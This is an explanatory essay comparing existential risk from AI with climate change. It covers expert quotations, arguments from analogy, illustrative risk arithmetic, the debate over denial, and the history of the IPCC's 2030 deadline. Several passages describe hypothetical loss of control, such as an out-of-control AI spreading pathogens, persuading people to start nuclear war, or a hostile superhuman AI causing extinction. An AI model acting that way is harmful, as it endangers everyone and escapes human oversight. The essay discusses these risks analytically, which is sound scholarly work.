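# Comparing existential risk from AI with climate change: urgency, calls to stop, and experts' judgement of their own field

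## How AI risk came to be compared with climate change

Since 2023, scientists, heads of AI companies, journalists and politicians have compared the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with climate change. Some do so to argue for caution with AI. Others argue that the alarm about AI goes too far, or that it draws attention away from climate change, which already kills people. Much of the disagreement arises because they often mean different things by "danger".

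### The two dangers and the words for their size

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere and traps heat. The resulting warming already causes deadlier heatwaves, stronger storms and failed harvests, and it increases with the total amount of carbon dioxide released.

The two main dangers from AI are that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves and that people use such systems to do harm on a mass scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described both to the news agency AFP, whose September 2026 explainer Prothom Alo published as *Doomsday tech*. He said an out-of-control system could spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war if humans were in the way of its goals. Russell added that these fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks human misuse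 is the higher risk for the next year or two.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". Under this definition, a permanent collapse of civilisation is existential even if some people survive it, but a war that kills hundreds of millions is not if the survivors can rebuild.

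A war of that kind is a global catastrophe, a disaster short of extinction. The threshold for a catastrophe is a convention, and it varies enormously. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practised forecasters estimated global risks, set it at the death of more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within five years. A survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* described in 2026, used a far lower threshold of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. The survey's more than 270 experts put the chance of such "catastrophic harm" from AI at 10% over five years if nobody adds safeguards. Readers need to know which threshold the experts used before comparing "a 10% chance of catastrophe" with a figure for climate change.

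*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the causes that scholars consider plausible, lists AI and climate change among the new threats that human activity has created, along with nuclear weapons and environmental degradation. It also warns of deep uncertainty throughout the subject, which is reasonable because there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk.

### The comparison enters public debate

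In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks, told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He had just left Google to speak freely about AI. In the full interview, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management reprinted, he said he did not want to devalue climate change and called it "a huge risk, too". He also thought that the remedy for climate change was easy to name, unlike the remedy for AI.

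Urgency is how soon people must act, which is separate from how much they stand to lose. A pan on fire is more urgent than a rotten roof, even if the roof will cost more to repair. Three days later, Fortune blurred this distinction. Its headline had Hinton calling AI a bigger threat than climate change, and the article, Daniel's (2023) *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, told readers that climate change "doesn't compare". Hinton may well have believed that, since he called AI an existential risk in the same interview, but the words Daniel quoted from him were about urgency. Hinton has since spoken more about the size of the risk. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though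 he added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The best-known warning of 2023 did not mention climate change. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers explained on the statement's web page that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help them do so.

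The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists climate scientists among the signatories but does not explain why the statement omits climate change from the risks it names alongside AI. One reason may be that the statement is about extinction, and a person can think climate change terrible without expecting it to kill everybody. The release also suggests a tactical reason. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and needed the same level of effort for AI. He would have had trouble citing carbon emissions as a similar success. But a reader who considers climate change the gravest problem today could easily take its omission as a slight.

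Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made the comparison that October, days before the British government's first AI summit. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he argued that the world should treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis. He said that governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate, that people were now living with the consequences, and that the world must not delay in the same way with AI.

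He was talking about the response to AI risk, but the press again reported his comment as a claim about the size of the risk. *Google UK's Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat* (Das, 2023) called AI "as dangerous as climate change" in its headline and "almost as dangerous" in its opening line. Anyone using these early comparisons to show how AI scientists ranked the two dangers should check the original quotations.

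Hassabis was less hopeful when he returned to the subject. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that when asked about international rules, he answered, "Just look at climate", and said the lack of cooperation did not bode well. In July 2026 he proposed that the United States set up a watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mount, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

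### Four uses of one comparison

By 2026 the comparison was common, and people used it to make quite different arguments. Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, used it in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026), an article for the Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit. He says that humanity has identified two risks on the scale of civilisation and takes only one of them seriously. He lists the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments, hundreds of billions of dollars and disclosure rules that bind listed companies in Australia as responses to climate change. He says the response to the risk of losing control over AI consists of a handful of underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments, and a research community small enough to fit into one conference hall. He grants that the climate effort is insufficient, but says it dwarfs the effort on AI.

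Chatonsky is persuading and proposing at once. It helps to take the uses apart, because each depends on different facts.

Hinton's remark ranks the two dangers, as does most of the newspaper debate of September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Chico Harlan of the New York Times reports opposing views in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟* ("Has AI overtaken climate change as a threat to human survival?"). Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, thinks AI is the greater existential risk. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy in California, says climate change is killing people now, while the danger from AI remains hypothetical.

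Ord and Stokes could both be right, because he ranks by the chance of ending humanity and she ranks by harm already under way. Bibek Bhattacharya and Sayantan Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, also put climate first. But in *Our house is on fire* they concede that odds of 10 to 25% for an AI disaster deserve to be taken seriously, even if the arithmetic behind them is unscientific. The climate writer Bill McKibben goes further in *A human environmentalism*. He calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat to the world he was born into, but thinks the possibility of mass death is a good reason to "pull the plug" on AI. So a person can rank climate change first and still want more caution about AI than Hinton asked for in 2023.

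Familiarity may also distort quick rankings of the two risks. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate the risks they know and fear new ones. If he is right, AI would seem more dangerous than climate change in 2026, whether or not it is.

**Persuading an audience.** According to IBTimes Australia, Bengio has said that climate change left people decades to respond and that AI may not. Hassabis makes a similar appeal when he warns about delay. Both speakers appeal to listeners who already believe the world acted too slowly on carbon emissions, and ask them to apply that regret to AI. The same comparison will probably hurt the speaker's case with listeners who think the world has done too much about emissions.

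Hassabis and Chatonsky both want a scientific body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. To justify copying a climate policy, the dangers must be similar, and the policy must have worked for reasons that also apply to AI. This makes Hassabis's position a little awkward, since he takes his model from the same international effort that he criticizes for being slow.

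President Trump, who calls climate change a hoax, used the comparison to discredit warnings about AI. Harlan reports that Trump claimed on social media that these warnings come from the same people who had recently predicted that climate change would end the world. Trump assumes the climate warnings were false and asks his readers to discount the AI warnings too.

### How an argument from analogy works

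Chatonsky and Trump both argue from analogy. In this kind of argument, a known case has features F and G, and a new case also has F, so the new case probably has G. The strength of the argument depends on whether F has much to do with G.

Chatonsky argues that loss of control over AI, like climate change, is a danger too large and too global to leave to the goodwill of individual actors, and so requires public institutions with real authority. Climate change clearly calls for such institutions because voluntary restraint falls short when each country keeps the benefit of the fuel it burns and spreads the damage over everyone. The inference to AI has some support if AI developers face a similar temptation. Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that they do. Prothom Alo recounts that in 2026 the company dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing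 that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate.

A critic can defeat an argument of this form by denying that the new case has the shared feature, by denying that this feature has any bearing on the inferred one, or by pointing to a difference that blocks the inference. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to the first when he tells Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers. Chatonsky himself suggests a difference that might block the inference. Climate scientists have thermometers, satellites, ice cores and a settled vocabulary for what to do, but researchers have no agreed way to verify that a highly capable AI system will do what people intend, so an institution for AI might have little to measure or enforce. Chatonsky proposes that the new body build the tests itself, which meets the objection but may not be feasible.

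Trump's version has the same form. It holds that the climate warning was false and that the same people issued the AI warning, and it infers that the AI warning is false too. Each step can be disputed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell built their reputations in computer science, so "the same people" is at best partly true, though climate scientists did sign the 2023 statement. The claim that the climate warning was false needs its own evidence. Even a person with a bad record on one subject can be right about another, unless the same fault of judgement produced both warnings.

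Many differences between AI and climate change do not weaken the analogy. Carbon dioxide is a gas and an AI model is software, for example, but that has no bearing on whether governments should wait. Even if the analogy fails, AI may still be dangerous, on evidence unrelated to the climate. Ranking the two dangers is hardly an argument from analogy. It requires a common measure, such as expected deaths or the probability of extinction, and very different dangers can still be compared in size.

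The comparison raises three questions that are specific enough to test. Campaigners on both subjects warn that time is running out, and often name a year. The first question is whether the record of such deadlines in climate politics gives people a reason to believe the ones for AI or to discount them. Campaigners on both also call for an immediate stop, so the second question is whether ending fossil fuel use and halting advanced AI are similar demands, with similar costs and chances of success. Critics say that specialists, including climate scientists and AI researchers, overrate the importance of their own field. The third question is whether they do, by how much, and whether this explains their alarm.

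## Where the two dangers are alike and where they differ

People who want governments to treat AI as they treat climate change are usually thinking of how, in both cases, a fairly small group profits from an activity while everybody else bears the risk. This comparison is largely right, and it helps governments understand how companies are likely to behave, but it is much less useful for judging how dangerous AI is.

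### How both dangers arise

Carbon emissions harm many people who did little to cause them. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes at Cambridge, reports in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that ten historical emitters account for over 75% of all national emissions to date. He calls this "public risks and private benefits". An AI developer could likewise harm people who never use its products. Investors and customers gain if a powerful system works, but a bad enough failure would kill people on the other side of the world.

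AI firms have more reason to be careful than oil firms, because their executives would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, while an oil executive could expect to die of old age before the worst of the warming. But this incentive is weaker than it looks, because a firm that races ahead keeps most of the profit and suffers only a small share of the loss.

Both activities also make money long before they do most of their harm. A coal plant earns money from its first day, and its carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet for centuries. AI companies earn revenue from today's systems, while the loss of control that Russell and others fear would come from later, more capable ones.

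Experts warned early about both dangers. Kemp recalls that a 1988 conference in Toronto called climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war", before most of today's warming had happened. This similarity is only weak evidence that the warnings about AI are right, because false alarms are also raised before any damage has occurred.

Competition between states makes restraint harder in both cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists races between developers and coordination failures among the things that make every AI risk worse. Developers who fear losing a race release systems before testing them properly. Economists describe climate politics similarly, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by burning fuel whatever the others do, and all end up worse off.

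Kemp thinks this description of climate politics is wrong. A country that closes its coal plants gets cleaner air even if no other country follows. By one estimate he cites, particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. If he is right, AI fits the dilemma better than climate change does. Kemp mentions some side benefits of slower AI development, such as less surveillance and disinformation, but a government that holds back its AI industry gets nothing as tangible as clean air. So voluntary restraint is probably even less reliable for AI than for carbon.

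The worst outcomes of both may also be permanent. According to Kemp, the West Antarctic ice sheet will probably be lost for good at about 2°C of warming, and cooling the planet back to today's temperature would not restore it. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and then install better safeguards. Humanity would survive the loss of the ice sheet, though, and people would have centuries to move away from the rising sea.

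These likenesses don't show that the danger from AI is real, which has to be judged on evidence about AI itself. Overusing antibiotics also harms other people, brings benefits now and harm later, and worries experts, but nobody concludes that it could end humanity. The likenesses do support the claim that if advanced AI is as dangerous as Hinton and Bengio think, companies and governments will probably do too little about it when left to themselves.

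### Differences that bear on caution

Climate scientists can measure the danger they warn about. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts human-caused warming at 1.38°C in 2025, rising by about 0.27°C per decade. Nobody can produce a similar number for the danger of losing control of AI. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased loan decisions. These incidents show that AI systems fail in practice, but counting them does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

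This weakens the case for AI caution where it relies on the credibility of climate science. Someone who trusts climate scientists because their measurements support their claims has no reason yet to trust forecasts about AI as much. It does much less to show that waiting is safe. If an AI catastrophe would come suddenly, the years before it would look as uneventful as they would if there were no danger.

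Scientists also understand how warming happens far better than how people might lose control of AI. More carbon dioxide traps more heat, and physicists can calculate roughly how much. Kemp reports that the IPCC's sixth assessment gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C of warming for a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations, narrower than the 1.5 to 4.5°C range scientists had given since about the 1970s. No such calculation links the computing power behind an AI model to the chance that people lose control of it, and researchers disagree about whether a very capable system would work against people at all.

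A disputed mechanism should lower a reasonable person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so this difference also weakens the case for caution. But it doesn't bring the probability close to zero. Someone who finds a 1% chance and a 20% chance equally believable should act as if the chance were about 10%. The contrast with climate change is also limited, because the settled physics covers only the warming itself. The effects of 3 or 4°C of warming on governments, trade and peace depend on how people respond, and experts disagree about that much as they do about AI.

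In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares climate change with a slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He says the climate equivalent of a fast takeoff would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week. Under the Paris Agreement, countries revise their pledges every five years, which suits a problem that grows by a fraction of a degree in that time but would be useless against one that arrives between two revisions. If AI could become dangerous within a few years, people must prepare before they see clear signs. If that is many decades away, they have time to learn more first, and the argument for haste is much weaker.

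Billions of people burn fuel to cook, heat their homes and travel, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI. This strengthens the case for caution about AI, because a precaution is worth more when regulators can enforce it. However, fossil fuel reserves are also concentrated. Kemp notes that six countries and one region of 18 countries hold over three quarters of them. This has hardly made climate policy easy, partly because the fossil fuel industry spent decades attacking the science and lobbying against limits. Rich AI companies could do the same, and a halt would also need agreement between rival governments.

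### What a year's delay costs

Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever released, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A year at 40 billion tonnes therefore adds

40 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.018°C.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a somewhat higher total of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, including emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use. That would cause just under 0.02°C of warming. The measured trend is higher, at 0.27°C per decade or 0.027°C a year, partly because methane and other gases also warm the planet. So each year of business as usual warms the planet by two or three hundredths of a degree.

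Campaigners often express the same facts as a carbon budget, which is how much carbon dioxide people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a limit. The Global Carbon Project put the budget in January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,055 billion tonnes for 2°C. By November the 1.5°C budget had fallen to 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions, according to the German news site ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) ("global CO2 emissions are rising"). The harm from emissions grows gradually, although a budget makes the limit sound like a cliff. On the day the budget runs out, the planet will be only a few hundredths of a degree warmer than a year earlier, and every tonne after that will do about as much harm as the tonne before.

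A year of delay probably matters more than this sum suggests, for two reasons. First, companies keep building coal plants and gas pipelines during that year, and then want to use them for decades. Kemp says earlier studies found that delay affects the cost of meeting a climate target more than anything else does. Second, parts of the climate system have tipping points, beyond which a change keeps going by itself. Kemp cites an assessment of 16 such parts, which found that six were likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C. If a threshold lies somewhere in that half-degree range and every point is equally likely, a year that adds 0.02°C has a 4% chance of crossing it. So climate change also has some all-or-nothing dangers, though losing an ice sheet or the coral reefs would not end humanity.

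The danger from advanced AI could be all-or-nothing as a whole. Take some invented numbers, which are for illustration only. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system this year, and a 20% chance that such a system, once built, causes a catastrophe that nobody survives. The chance of total loss from this year is then

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

A 1% chance that all eight billion people die in a given year works out to an average of 80 million deaths, although the actual number would be either zero or eight billion. If the 5% chance of somebody building the system recurs each year until somebody succeeds, there is about a 40% chance that the system will exist within ten years, and about an 8% chance of catastrophe.

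Given these numbers, people can learn less by waiting about the danger from AI than about climate change. Governments get a new measurement after each year of warming and can cut emissions faster if it is bad. But they learn little from a year of AI development without a catastrophe, because such a year would be 99% likely even if the danger were as large as assumed. That is a reason to start on precautions early.

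It is a much weaker reason to delay AI itself. If the whole world emitted nothing for a year and then carried on as before, the planet would stay about 0.02°C cooler, provided nobody burned the unused fuel later. A year's pause in AI would not by itself bring a lasting reduction in risk. If developers stop for twelve months and then build the same system with the same 20% chance of disaster, everyone gets one more year of safety, which is worth having, but the pause has only postponed the risk.

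If researchers instead use the year to reduce the 20% risk of total loss to 15%, and somebody will build the system sooner or later, the pause removes five percentage points of risk, which is five times the risk that the year itself carried. If the careful developers pause while a careless rival catches up, the 20% might rise to 25%, and the pause will have added five points. Someone who argues for delay because time is short therefore needs to explain what people will do with the time, or why the danger will fall anyway.

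### Is climate change itself an existential risk?

Anyone who ranks AI above climate change as a threat to human survival needs an estimate for both. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and AI a 1 in 10 chance. Kemp explains that Ord reached the climate figure by estimating the direct effects of warming and finding that they would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The philosopher William MacAskill concluded that warming could not make large-scale farming impossible.

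Ord and MacAskill are probably right about these direct effects. Even under far more warming than anyone expects this century, people could still live in the cooler regions, and most land would stay above sea level. Kemp objects that they answered an easier question than the one that matters. People could die out on a planet that remains habitable if warming set off wars, famines and epidemics.

Some people who accept a low figure try to account for indirect effects with a multiplier. They start from a direct risk of, say, 1 in 10,000, and assume that the indirect effects together are at most ten times as large, which gives 1 in 1,000. Nothing supports the factor of ten. The shooting of an archduke in Sarajevo in 1914 killed two people directly, and nobody could have estimated its indirect effects by multiplying that number. A better argument for the low figure is that a war between great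 powers usually has other causes, such as a rising rival or a disputed territory, so climate change is only one strain among many.

Most economic models predict that several degrees of warming would make the economy modestly smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise be, though still much larger than today. These models generally leave out war and mass migration, so they cannot show that war is unlikely.

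Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think it is a mistake to ask "is climate change an existential risk?", for three reasons. First, a threat to human existence is a matter of likelihood, so a yes or no answer is uninformative. Second, climate change is many different effects rather than one event, and the people affected differ in how well they can cope. Third, the usual definitions of existential risk refer to humanity's "potential", which depends on what each author hopes humanity will become. Kemp points out that, under the usual definition, even a decision to limit economic growth for the sake of the planet could count as an existential catastrophe, because it might stop humanity from ever reaching the highest possible level of technology.

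They would ask instead how much climate change adds to the total risk that society faces. In their view, a world that cooperates and adapts might cope with 3°C of warming, but the same warming could be catastrophic in a world full of conflict, inequality and autonomous weapons. Kemp offers some historical support from the Maya city of Caracol, which went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during the other, when war and inequality had already weakened it. One city is weak evidence for a claim about the planet, but the case does show that the effects of a climate shock don't depend only on its size.

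Kemp also sketches how an extinction might happen. In his story, warming has reached 4°C by 2075, partly because machine learning has increased energy demand. NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which raises international tensions, and deepfakes raise them further. A nuclear war disables the spraying, so the warming it had held back arrives within decades. A modified smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

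He calls the story speculative and says "we do not know" how likely such an ending is, which he says is also true of every other suspected cause of human extinction. He also blames a lack of research for this uncertainty. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, over 60% of the IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in existing IPCC reports are that high. "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Kemp and others, set out a research agenda to fill the gap, covering extreme long-term states of the Earth, mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and how climate change combines with other threats.

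Some people object to this agenda because they fear that dwelling on worst cases encourages fatalism. Beard and Kemp answer that researchers owe the public an honest account of the risks, whatever its effect on morale. They also cite an exchange in which Bhowmik and colleagues criticised "Climate Endgame", a paper by Kemp and colleagues, who replied that democratic climate action and the study of extreme risks are "not in tension". That seems right about research, but it leaves open how likely the worst cases are.

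The low estimates may well be too low, because a small doubt about how well societies cope with moderate warming can matter as much as the whole chance of extreme warming. To use invented numbers again, if there is a 1% chance of more than 6°C of warming, and that would certainly destroy civilisation, the risk is 1%. If there is also a 50% chance of between 3 and 6°C, and a 2% chance that this would be enough to destroy civilisation, that adds another 1% and doubles the total.

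However, a fair comparison has to count indirect effects for both dangers. Russell's example of an AI system that persuades people to start a nuclear war is also an indirect effect, so if it counts against AI, climate change should not be judged only by heat and flooding.

Ord's ranking probably still holds, at least for extinction. In Kemp's scenario, warming leads to extinction only in combination with a nuclear war, a failed attempt to cool the planet and an engineered virus, and AI already plays a part. A hostile AI more capable than people, if such a thing is possible, would not need so many other disasters to cause extinction. The most severe warming would also come late in the century, and if very powerful AI arrives decades earlier, it will by then have either solved much of the climate problem or caused a worse one. But the ranking is a judgement. Kemp calls Ord's precise figure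 for climate change "largely baseless", and the same criticism applies to Ord's figure for AI.

### The comparison with religious prophecy

Some critics accept climate warnings but reject AI warnings because the latter remind them of religion. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers expected God to end history and give the faithful glorious new bodies. Some AI enthusiasts expect machines to bring a similar break, after which people will live on as uploaded minds in a perfect world. Every past prophecy of the end of the world has failed, so the critics say a new one deserves belief only if something about it makes it more reliable than the old ones.

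In their view, climate science passes this test and AI forecasting does not. Climate scientists have made testable predictions, most of which turned out to be right. They also describe a gradual process in which each extra tonne of carbon dioxide has a known effect. Predictions of an AI catastrophe involve a sudden break with all past experience, and they come from a field whose researchers have promised too much since the 1950s.

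A warning's resemblance to religious prophecy proves little. Any warning that humanity might end, even a correct one, will have something in common with the Book of Revelation. Climate activism also has themes of sin, repentance and coming judgement, and opponents of climate policy have mocked it as a religion for years. If resemblance were enough to discredit a warning, it would discredit climate science too. The failure of every past prophecy that humanity would end is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

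The comparison also applies to only some warnings about AI. Someone who worries that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, for example, is not expecting salvation, a new body or the end of history.

Climate scientists deserve more confidence when they predict the temperature than AI researchers do when they predict a loss of control, because climate scientists have measurements and a tested theory. This would be true even if no religion had ever predicted the end of the world. It does not mean that climate change should come first, because a less certain danger can still deserve more effort if it is much larger or much closer.

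### The charge of denial

Yampolskiy argues that people who dismiss AI risk resemble people who deny that human activity is warming the planet, and that they could do similar damage by delaying safeguards. He collects insults they have directed at researchers who worry about AI, such as "crypto-religious". He suggests that intelligent people might hold such views because they have never read the literature, have attacked weak versions of the arguments, or work in an industry that regulation would hurt. He recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

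Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", so his charge of denial depends on such a consensus existing. He claims that there is a broad consensus in "the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and as evidence he points to open letters with thousands of signatures, new research centres, and industry groups that have safety among their aims. But the agreement he describes is that people should spend resources on making AI safe and beneficial. A person can sign a letter saying so and still think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

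Agreement among AI safety researchers is also weaker evidence of danger than agreement among climate scientists, because many people go into AI safety already worried, while people can study the atmosphere without any prior view about the danger of warming. AI researchers as a whole remain divided. Yampolskiy himself cites a 2009 panel of the main American AI society, whose members were sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

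He calls such people the "wrong experts", since someone who builds AI is not necessarily an expert on its safety. He has a point, as a software developer may know little about security. But if only safety researchers count as experts, and doubters seldom become safety researchers, then doubt among other computer scientists, however widespread, could never show that there is no consensus.

Yampolskiy reserves "denial" for people who reject any risk from existing AI systems. He thinks "skepticism" is the fair word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that do not exist yet. The debate about extinction is mostly about future systems, so by his own definitions, little of the comparison with climate denial applies to it.

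Kemp's point about conflicts of interest is better, though AI companies do not behave quite like oil companies. He describes how oil firms suppressed their own climate research and paid for campaigns to discredit other people's. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement that their products might cause human extinction, and kept building them. A financial interest can lead people to deny a danger, but in this case it seems to have led them to admit it and insist that they are the right people to handle it.

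### How small a risk deserves attention

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price thinks AI risk deserves attention even if most of the doubts about it are reasonable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he sets out a rule that engineers already follow: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals send many healthy people with chest pain for tests because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks the people who want to dismiss the danger from AI should bear the burden of proof because the stakes are so high.

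Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harm AI does now. He says the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the confidence needed when eight billion lives are at stake, though he does not claim to know that the danger is real. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future harms, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

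His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the agency's engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. The example is well chosen but a little too convenient, because the engineers who gave the warning had data on the seals, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a superintelligent machine.

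Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to acceptable risk. At about three serious accidents a year and 100,000 flights a day, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. The invented figure of 1% a year used earlier would be 100,000 times higher. But AI has no natural unit like a flight for measuring risk. A limit of 1 in 10 million per year allows about a hundred times as much risk as the same limit per century, and Price does not say which he means.

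Critics say that nobody has real probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replies that people who manage risks nearly always work with rough, contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a decision. He is right, but any weakness in those estimates also weakens his argument.

The other objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to do some enormous harm unless you give him your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always make the threat bigger until, on a strict calculation, you should hand it over. If we took every tiny probability seriously, any crank could stop any project. Price grants that this is a real problem but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". So he too relies on expert opinion, and someone who thinks those experts exaggerate will not accept his reply.

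Price's argument is strongest as a case for giving the risk attention. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing eight billion people is an average loss of 800,000 lives, and the salaries of a few thousand researchers are a small price for reducing it. Halting AI development would cost far more, so supporters of a halt need to show that it would lower the danger, not just that the danger is large enough to deserve attention.

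The rule also applies to the remedies. Beard and Kemp warn of "response risks", in which a response does more harm than the danger it addresses. Their climate example is spraying particles to reflect sunlight, which would probably make an average future safer but the worst futures worse. They also mention that fear of widely available weapons of mass destruction could be used to justify a mass surveillance state. A government that took emergency powers to control AI might never give them up, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. By Price's rule, even a small chance of that deserves attention before anyone grants such powers.

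## The record of deadlines and dated warnings

Trump's case against the AI warnings depends on the claim that climate scientists said the world would soon end and were wrong. The record partly supports him, since campaigners, politicians and some scientists have named years for disasters that never came. But scientists' projections of the planet's temperature have a much better record, and people often confuse them with the failed predictions of disaster.

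A dated warning is a public claim that harm will come, or that people must act, by a stated year. The best-known recent example is the claim that the world had twelve years left from 2018.

### What the IPCC wrote about 2030

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which it published in October 2018. The year 2030 appears in two of the report's main findings, one about temperature and one about emissions.

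In *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1°C, and expected warming to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. They also looked at modelled futures in which warming stays below 1.5°C or overshoots it only slightly. In these, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, which means that people then remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. To stay below 2°C, emissions would have to fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

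So each date is a deadline for meeting a particular temperature target, and Allen and colleagues did not give a year in which civilisation ends. A government that accepts 2°C of warming instead of 1.5°C has about twenty more years to reach net zero, but the extra half degree would do real damage. Allen and colleagues projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.

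The twelve-year figure was also very rough. The IPCC estimated that, from the end of 2017, people could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 580 billion tonnes and keep an even chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, those budgets would last 10 years and nearly 14 years. A different way of measuring the planet's temperature gave budgets of 570 and 770 billion tonnes, which would last nearly 14 and just over 18 years. The budgets could also be 400 billion tonnes larger or smaller, a difference of more than nine years of emissions, because it was uncertain how strongly the climate responds.

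### How a target date became a date of doom

The Guardian covered the report on the day it came out, in Jonathan Watts's story *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (2018). The word "catastrophe" replaced the 1.5°C target, so readers could no longer tell from the headline that the twelve years applied to one particular, strict target. A few months later ThinkProgress, a progressive American news site, wrote that the world needed sharp emissions cuts by 2030 to have any plausible chance of averting catastrophic climate change.

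In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of the US Congress, gave the deadline without the remaining conditions. According to Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), she said that young people understood there were only twelve years left or "the world is going to end". At a televised town hall she cited the IPCC and said that climate change has "an expiration date", according to Reason's *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Is Wrong*.

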